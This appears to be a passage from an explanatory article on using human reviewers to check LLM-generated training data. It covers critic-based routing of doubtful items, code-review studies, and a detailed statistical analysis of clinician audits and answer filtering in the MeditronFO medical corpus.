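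The tests of trained models fit this explanation. Training on CoachLM's revisions improved instruction following by an average of 29.9% in Liu and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons. But in Hu and colleagues' tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, a model trained on CoachLM's version of Alpaca scored slightly lower than one trained on the original.

### Sending people the doubtful items

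Developers can also save time by having a model decide what people should review. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labels every item, and a critic model estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People then check the items with the highest estimates until the review budget runs out. The critic usually worked best when it was a different model from the labeller, and when it reasoned step by step before giving its estimate.

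Lin and colleagues used the labels to train small classifiers. For the table, GPT-4o was both labeller and critic. The last three columns give each classifier's accuracy.

| Task | Share people reviewed | GPT-4o labels only | With ACT | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects in photos | 11.5% | 81.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Types of clothing | 21.8% | 82.9 | 89.2 | 93.0 |
| Models of car | 9.6% | 83.7 | 86.0 | 87.9 |
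| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 79.0 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 60.7 | 68.2 | 70.2 |
| Questions about medical scans | 30.2% | 61.0 | 67.0 | 67.8 |

ACT closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o's labels and human labels on all six tasks, while people reviewed roughly a tenth to a third of the data. The researchers set the share of data people reviewed for each task equal to GPT-4o's error rate, which a developer would have to estimate from a checked sample. They also treated the human labels as correct, so the results don't account for reviewers' mistakes. All six tasks have a fixed list of answers, and the researchers did not test ACT on the harder task of finding one wrong claim in a long response.

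### A budget of 100 reviews

Suppose a developer has 1,000 generated pairs, 100 of them wrong, and can pay for 100 reviews. A critic model sorts the pairs by how likely they are to be wrong.

| Critic's estimated chance of error | Pairs | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 2% | 700 | 30 |

The critic's estimates are accurate for the first two groups. It underestimates the number of errors in the third, at 14 instead of 30, because it gets some of the same things wrong as the generator.

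If people fix 80% of the errors they see, reviewing 100 random pairs fixes eight errors, while reviewing the 100 most doubtful pairs fixes 40. A second 100 reviews, spent on the middle group, fixes only eight more, and a third 100 fixes another eight.

After 300 reviews, 44 errors remain. Reviewers saw but missed 14 of them, and the critic was confident about the other 30. These 30 may also be the most harmful if many of them repeat the same misconception.

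In Jain and colleagues' study, a fact-checking model judged each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, which leaves about 236 errors. People reviewed the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less, which contained about 111 of the errors. The other 125 or so, more than half, received no human review.

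Human review still raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when reviewers saw the model's evidence. Even perfect reviewers could have raised it only to about 93.5%, because they would not have seen the 125 errors the model made with confidence. Sending everything to the same people would not have helped either, since the model was more accurate than they were where it was confident.

The method helps even less when a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. On Xu and colleagues' mixture of knowledge, reading and deception tests, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% alone and 69.3% when doubtful items were sent to people. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 percentage points.

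### Reaching the confident errors

Random selection gives every item some chance of review. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this in which the chance rises with the critic's doubt. The classifier then trains with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_i^{(m)} + \left(\ell_i - \ell_i^{(m)}\right)\frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $\ell_i^{(m)}$ is the loss on item $i$ with the model's label, and $\ell_i$ is the loss with a person's label. The chance that a person reviews the item is $\pi_i$, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if someone does and 0 otherwise. If an item had a 5% chance of review and a person corrects it, the correction counts 20 times, to make up for similar items that nobody reviewed. On average, this gives the same loss as having people label every item.

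In practice, the large weights made training unreliable, and the classifier was right on only 11.5% of the car photos. The version of ACT in the table avoids this by always reviewing the most doubtful items and never reviewing the rest. The average result doesn't hold for that version, because an item with no chance of review can't be corrected.

A compromise is to review most of the doubtful items and a small random sample of the others. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a random sample of 20 from the confident group would have about a 58% chance of including at least one error. This is an inefficient way to fix individual pairs, but if the error turns out to be a repeated misconception, such as the false rule about Australian healthcare, the developer can search the whole dataset for it.

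A different kind of check can also help. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling system that prioritises items on which the model has little confidence and hand-written rules disagree. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise code with inserted bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics that wrote out their objections still found the bug about 54% of the time.

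### Which errors people and models find

If people and models find different errors, a developer can give each the work they do best. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ELABORATION* on 300 programming contest problems. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the solutions, then revised them using compiler error messages and comments from OpenAI's o1-mini. Five computer science graduate students then described the remaining bugs, and GPT-4 Turbo revised the code again.

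| Type of bug | Original code | After automatic review | After human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic (such as a missing import or declaration) | 33 | 10 | 1 |
| Semantic, total | 350 | 239 | 123 |
| Incomplete solution | 142 | 99 | 55 |
| Wrong logic | 87 | 33 | 12 |
| Wrong calculation | 23 | 25 | 4 |
| Inefficient solution | 23 | 20 | 19 |

Automatic review removed 70% of the syntactic bugs but only 32% of the semantic ones, which are mistakes in what the program does. Human review then removed about half of the remaining semantic bugs. Only 23% of the bugs that the automatic review reported were real, compared with 81% of those that the student reviewers reported. The share of problems solved rose from 33% to 38% after automatic review and to 62% after human review.

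Yang and colleagues conclude that people and models have complementary strengths. The results only partly support this, because the students reviewed the code after the automatic stage had removed most of the syntactic bugs. The students might have found those bugs just as easily. They may also have had an advantage, since the dataset includes correct solutions for human reviewers to consult.

McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT found more bugs than experienced contractors, while o1-mini did much worse than the students. The type of code may explain part of the difference, because CriticGPT also struggled with contest problems. CriticGPT was also trained specifically to write critiques, and o1-mini was not. Current models are much better at contest programming than GPT-4 Turbo or o1-mini, so models probably compare better with human reviewers now. Inefficient solutions were hard both to catch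 and to fix, and they were often the cause when GPT-4 Turbo failed to fix a bug that a reviewer had correctly identified. Yang and colleagues suggest that people may need to edit such code themselves.

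## Clinicians in the MeditronFO pipeline

In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review the prompts and some of the examples for MeditronFO, a training set for medical chatbots. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated most of the 533,888 examples. The developers, at the Swiss technology university EPFL, published the data, prompts and code, so outsiders can see where clinicians took part.

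The table shows how the first version, from May 2026, was made up. It had 601,519 examples.

| Part | Where the questions came from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | Existing medical exams and questions from patients | 216,719 |
| Generated exam questions | gpt-oss-120b, shown five public questions as a guide | 214,654 |
| Guideline questions | gpt-oss-120b, given one clinical guideline and asked for ten questions | 145,681 |
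| Generated cases | gpt-oss-120b, shown five case descriptions by experts | 24,465 |

The generator wrote the questions in the last three parts, which made up 64% of the examples. It also wrote the answers.

### Four clinicians and the prompts

Before generating data in bulk, the developers asked four physicians to review the prompts. Between them, the four had worked in Europe, the United States and several African settings, in fields that included emergency medicine, paediatrics and surgery. For each prompt template, they independently read three question-answer pairs and settled disagreements by discussion. There were three templates, one of them with two variants, so they probably read between nine and twelve pairs in all. Their review led to four changes:

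- The prompts restricted "controversial" and "outdated" content. The clinicians had this narrowed to protect treatments that are still standard where hospitals have few resources.
- Each case now has to describe how the illness developed and where the patient was, because both affect which diseases are likely.
- The prompts now treat questions and answers differently. A realistic question can include misleading details, but the answer has to follow the evidence.
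- The developers excluded weak sources, such as the website WikiDoc, and phrasing that assumed an American setting.

This was an efficient use of the clinicians' time. A change to the guideline template affects every guideline question, and a programmer would probably have seen nothing wrong with a rule against outdated treatments.

But three examples per template can't reveal a defect that is visible only across many questions. According to a language model that the developers used to label the first version's questions, cardiology made up 3.7% of the public questions and 32.7% of the generated exam questions, while lung medicine made up 2.9% and 32.2%. The share about adults was 35.8% in the public questions and 84.6% in the generated ones, although the developers had listed children and older people among the groups that public questions neglect. Part of that difference may exist only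 because generated cases state the patient's age more often.

### One clinician and 60 items

One clinician also audited 60 items from an earlier version of the corpus and rejected ten, or 16.7%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 8% to 29%. In a corpus of 533,888 examples, that would mean between 44,000 and 152,000 bad ones. The audit doesn't give the current error rate, because the corpus has changed since and is now 11% smaller than the first version.

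The range would be almost as wide if the corpus had only 5,000 examples, because an audit's precision depends on how many items people check and hardly at all on what fraction of the data those items make up. Other projects check similarly few. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLLM*, audited 120 of 1.2 million training examples, or about one in 10,000, as in the MeditronFO audit. Two of three graduate students rated each example, so the researchers could at least measure how far the raters agreed. An audit by one clinician can't show whether a colleague would have rejected the same ten items.

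The publicity for MeditronFO suggests more checking than this. EPFL's announcement refers to "clinician-reviewed synthetic data", and the project's web page, *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) from EPFL's LiGHT Lab, calls the corpus "clinician-audited". Readers could easily conclude that clinicians had read most of the data. The first version of the paper, however, acknowledges that the prompt review can limit systematic errors but not errors in individual items.

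### How the LLM judges compared

The developers gave the same 60 items to two LLM judges. The clinician had found six factual errors and four hallucinations (invented details). Each judge found three of the factual errors and one of the hallucinations.

These counts are too small to show how good the judges are. A judge that finds three errors out of six might have a long-run detection rate anywhere from 12% to 88%, and for one out of four the range is 1% to 81%. The results also don't show how much a second judge adds. Together, the two judges found four of the ten faults if they caught the same ones, and eight if they caught entirely different ones. The tests of larger panels described earlier suggest that the two judges' misses would overlap more than chance predicts.

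Simple agreement is a misleading way to compare a judge with a clinician here, because most items are sound. A judge that accepted all 60 would agree with the clinician on 50 of them, or 83%, without finding a single error. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rejects items.

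Suppose a judge rejects four of the ten faulty items and, by mistake, four of the 50 sound ones. It agrees with the clinician on 4 + 46 = 50 items, the same 83% as the judge that accepts everything. The clinician rejects 10/60 of the items and this judge rejects 8/60, so by chance they would agree on

$$p_e = \frac{10}{60}\times\frac{8}{60} + \frac{50}{60}\times\frac{52}{60} = 0.744$$

Kappa is therefore (0.833 − 0.744) ÷ (1 − 0.744), or 0.35. For the judge that accepts everything, chance agreement is also 83%, so kappa is zero.

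For the first version of the paper, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also calculated kappa for an LLM judge that compares two models' answers to the same clinical question. The 204 human raters could pick either answer or call a tie. A rater's kappa with the consensus of the others averaged 0.32, and the judge's kappa with the whole panel was 0.23. With ties left out, the figures were 0.54 and 0.49. The judge agreed with the raters slightly less than a typical rater did, but the raters did not agree very closely with one another either.

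The judge did worse on safety. People rated the answer they preferred 0.76 points higher for harmlessness than the one they rejected, on a five-point scale. For the judge, the difference was 0.03. A halo effect may explain part of the human difference, since raters scored their preferred answer higher on all nine criteria. But a judge that gives nearly every answer the same harmlessness score is of little use for finding dangerous ones, and the developers advise against using it to decide whether a model is safe to deploy.

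### Eight attempts at the stored answer

A program checks far more of the corpus than any clinician did. Each multiple-choice question has a stored answer, such as "C". The generator answers the question up to eight times, and the pipeline keeps the first response that reaches the stored answer. If all eight attempts fail, the pipeline drops the question.

How well the filter checks correctness depends on where the stored answer came from. For the public exam questions, it came from the people who set the exam, so the filter removes responses that reach the wrong conclusion, along with some questions that are too hard for the generator. For the generated questions, it came from gpt-oss-120b, so the filter tests only whether the model reaches the same answer again.

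That test can still catch some errors. If the generator mistakenly stored "B" when its reasoning led to "C", or wrote a question whose stored answer makes no sense, it may never choose the stored answer again. But if it has learned something false about a drug, it will probably reach the same wrong answer on the first attempt.

The filter is also lenient, because a question passes if just one of eight attempts matches the stored answer. If the generator gives the stored answer with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the question passes with probability $1-(1-p)^8$.

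| Chance of giving the stored answer on one attempt | Chance that the question survives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

A model guessing at random among five options would have a 20% chance of matching the stored answer on each attempt, so 83% of its questions would pass the filter within eight attempts. The filter can also make a bad example worse. Suppose the stored answer is wrong and the generator chooses the right one 80% of the time. The pipeline discards those correct responses and keeps one that supports the wrong answer, which the student then trains on. If the pipeline required five matches out of eight, only about 1% of such questions would survive, but it would also lose more of the hard questions.

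The filter misses other errors because it checks only the final choice. A response that relies on an invented trial result or a wrong dose can still pass if it reaches the right letter. Open-ended questions have no letter to compare, so the generated cases go unchecked, even though they are the part most like a real consultation.

For the guideline questions, the generator was given the guideline and instructed to use nothing else, so the stored answers should depend less on what it learned in training. A reviewer could also check those answers against the same guideline.

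In a later experiment, the developers had Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B answer the same questions. After filtering, 543,135 examples remained, slightly more than with gpt-oss-120b, so the stored answers are not just peculiarities of the model that wrote them. Most may well be right, but the two models could also share some misconceptions, and the filter can't distinguish those from correct answers.

### The arithmetic of checking everything

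At two minutes each, reading all 533,888 examples would take one clinician 17,796 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Dividing the work, the four who reviewed the prompts would still need more than two years. By comparison, training all six models in the first version of the paper took 723 GPU-hours. Two minutes is an optimistic estimate, because it may be enough time to read an example but is often not enough to look up a dose.

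Estimating the error rate is much cheaper than correcting every example. Suppose a clinician checks $n$ random items and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

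| Items checked with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Bad examples that could remain | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 26,700 | 2 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 5,300 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 530 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 53 | 1,000 hours |

Even if the clinician had found nothing wrong with the 60 items, more than 26,000 examples could still have been bad. The approximation is too rough for the prompt review, but the exact calculation shows that if all three pairs reviewed from a template are sound, the error rate for that template could still be as high as 63%. The review was useful because the clinicians found problems, since clean results would have been only weak evidence that the data was sound.

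The limits in the table assume that the clinician notices every error. If the clinician notices only half of them, the limit rises to $6/n$, or 2% after 300 clean items. The limits also apply to the corpus as a whole. The generated cases made up only 4% of the first version, so a random audit of 300 items would include about 12 of them. Even if all 12 were clean, the error rate among the generated cases could still exceed 20%. A developer most concerned about the open-ended cases should sample them separately.

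A second audit of 300 MeditronFO items would take about ten hours of reading at this pace. If the error rate were still near 17%, the margin of error would shrink to about four percentage points. This precision would be enough to show whether the changes since the first audit had reduced the rate substantially, but the audit would not remove the remaining errors.

### What the trained models show

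The developers fine-tuned several open models on the corpus, including two sizes of Apertus, a Swiss model whose training data are also public. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions, the score on HealthBench, and accuracy on IFEval, the test of following precise instructions. In HealthBench, a language model grades answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. The developers trained the larger Apertus model twice on each set of answers.

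| Model | Medical multiple choice | HealthBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 46.5 | 26.0 | 70.1 |
| Trained on gpt-oss-120b's answers | 49.8 | 42.1 | 38.6 |
| Trained on Qwen3.8's answers | 49.8 | 42.5 | 49.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 50.6 | 39.4 | 63.4 |
| Trained on gpt-oss-120b's answers | 55.9, 55.2 | 49.3, 49.5 | 42.9, 41.4 |
| Trained on Qwen3.8's answers | 54.0, 54.5 | 50.6, 49.9 | 49.7, 49.4 |

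The medical gains are clear, especially on HealthBench, and far larger than the differences between repeated runs. But after training on gpt-oss-120b's answers, the smaller model followed the precise instructions in IFEval a little over half as often as before. That could matter in a clinic, for example if a doctor asks for a summary in a fixed format.

In the first version of the paper, the developers tried to prevent this loss by adding general instruction data equal to 10% of the mixture. Apertus-70B's IFEval score recovered from 41.0 to 61.9, but its HealthBench score fell from 40.1 to 32.6, almost back to the 32.3 it had before any medical training. These HealthBench scores came from a different grader, so they are not comparable with those in the table. The model still did well on most of the multiple-choice tests. Since a small amount of non-medical data removed nearly all the HealthBench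 gain, that gain may depend more on the style of the answers than on medical knowledge.

These scores don't show what the clinicians contributed, because every trained model used data from the revised prompts. The closest thing to a test is another experiment from the first version, in which the developers removed one part of the corpus at a time and retrained Apertus-70B.

| Training data | Medical average | HealthBench |
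|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| Without public questions | 49.7 | 40.2 |
| Without generated exam questions | 52.7 | 52.0 |
| Without guideline questions | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Without generated cases | 53.7 | 51.4 |

Removing the public questions hurt performance by far the most. Removing any one of the three parts whose prompts the clinicians had reviewed changed the HealthBench score by half a point or less. Those parts may still have been useful, because the remaining two may have made up for the missing one. The generated cases did help in another comparison, where an LLM judge preferred the trained model to the original 79.6% of the time when the training data included them and 75.5% when it didn't. But removing a part also removes its questions and answers, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a better prompt.

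To measure the clinicians' contribution, the developers would need to generate equal-sized datasets from the original and revised prompts and train the same model on each. The effect might be too small to detect, since two runs with identical data differed by up to 0.7 points on the multiple-choice average. A blind audit of both datasets would be a more direct test, because the clinicians revised the prompts to improve the medical content rather than to raise scores.

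### When clinicians disagree

An audit also needs a standard for what counts as an error. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues measured how much clinicians agreed with one another, and on safety the score was only 0.306, where 1 is perfect agreement.

This changes how to read the comparison with the LLM judges. Suppose a second clinician had audited the same 60 items, had also rejected a sixth of them, and had a kappa of 0.3 with the first. The share of items that both would reject is

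$$p^2 + \kappa\,p(1-p) = \frac{1}{36} + 0.3 \times \frac{5}{36} = 0.069$$

That is about four of the 60. The second clinician would have confirmed only four of the first one's ten rejections and added about six others. Each LLM judge also found four of the ten faults, so by this standard it may have done no worse than the second clinician, as long as it did not reject many more sound items.

The calculation probably understates how well clinicians would agree about factual errors, because they can look up whether a drug is safe in pregnancy but have to use judgment to assess the overall safety of a long response. It is reasonable to treat a clinician's verdict on factual errors as close to the truth and the judges' misses as real misses, but it would be a mistake to treat one clinician's verdict on safety as the correct answer.

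Some disagreement between clinicians comes from where they work. In one of the paper's published examples, a radiologist in Lausanne asked about a young man with abdominal pain and unstable circulation after a bicycle accident, and two models both recommended a CT scan. Traditional trauma teaching is to examine such a patient with ultrasound at the bedside and operate without delay, but some hospitals with a scanner close to the emergency room now scan unstable patients. Clinicians from two hospitals could therefore give opposite verdicts on the same answer and each be correct for their own hospital.

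The LLM judge rated both answers harmless but preferred the one from the MeditronFO model, partly because it described the hospital's scanners and software in detail. None of this equipment was mentioned in the question, and the judge could not check whether the details were true.

The four clinicians who reviewed the prompts allowed for treatments that are standard in some settings and outdated in others. A reviewer can do the same for a single example like this one by adding the missing condition to the question, such as whether a scanner is available, or by having the response explain how the right choice depends on it. This is better than averaging the clinicians' verdicts or taking a majority vote, which would not settle the case because the result would depend on which hospitals supplied the reviewers. Where clinicians still disagree after the example is revised, the dataset can record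 both verdicts and the reasons, so that later users don't mistake one person's judgment for established fact.
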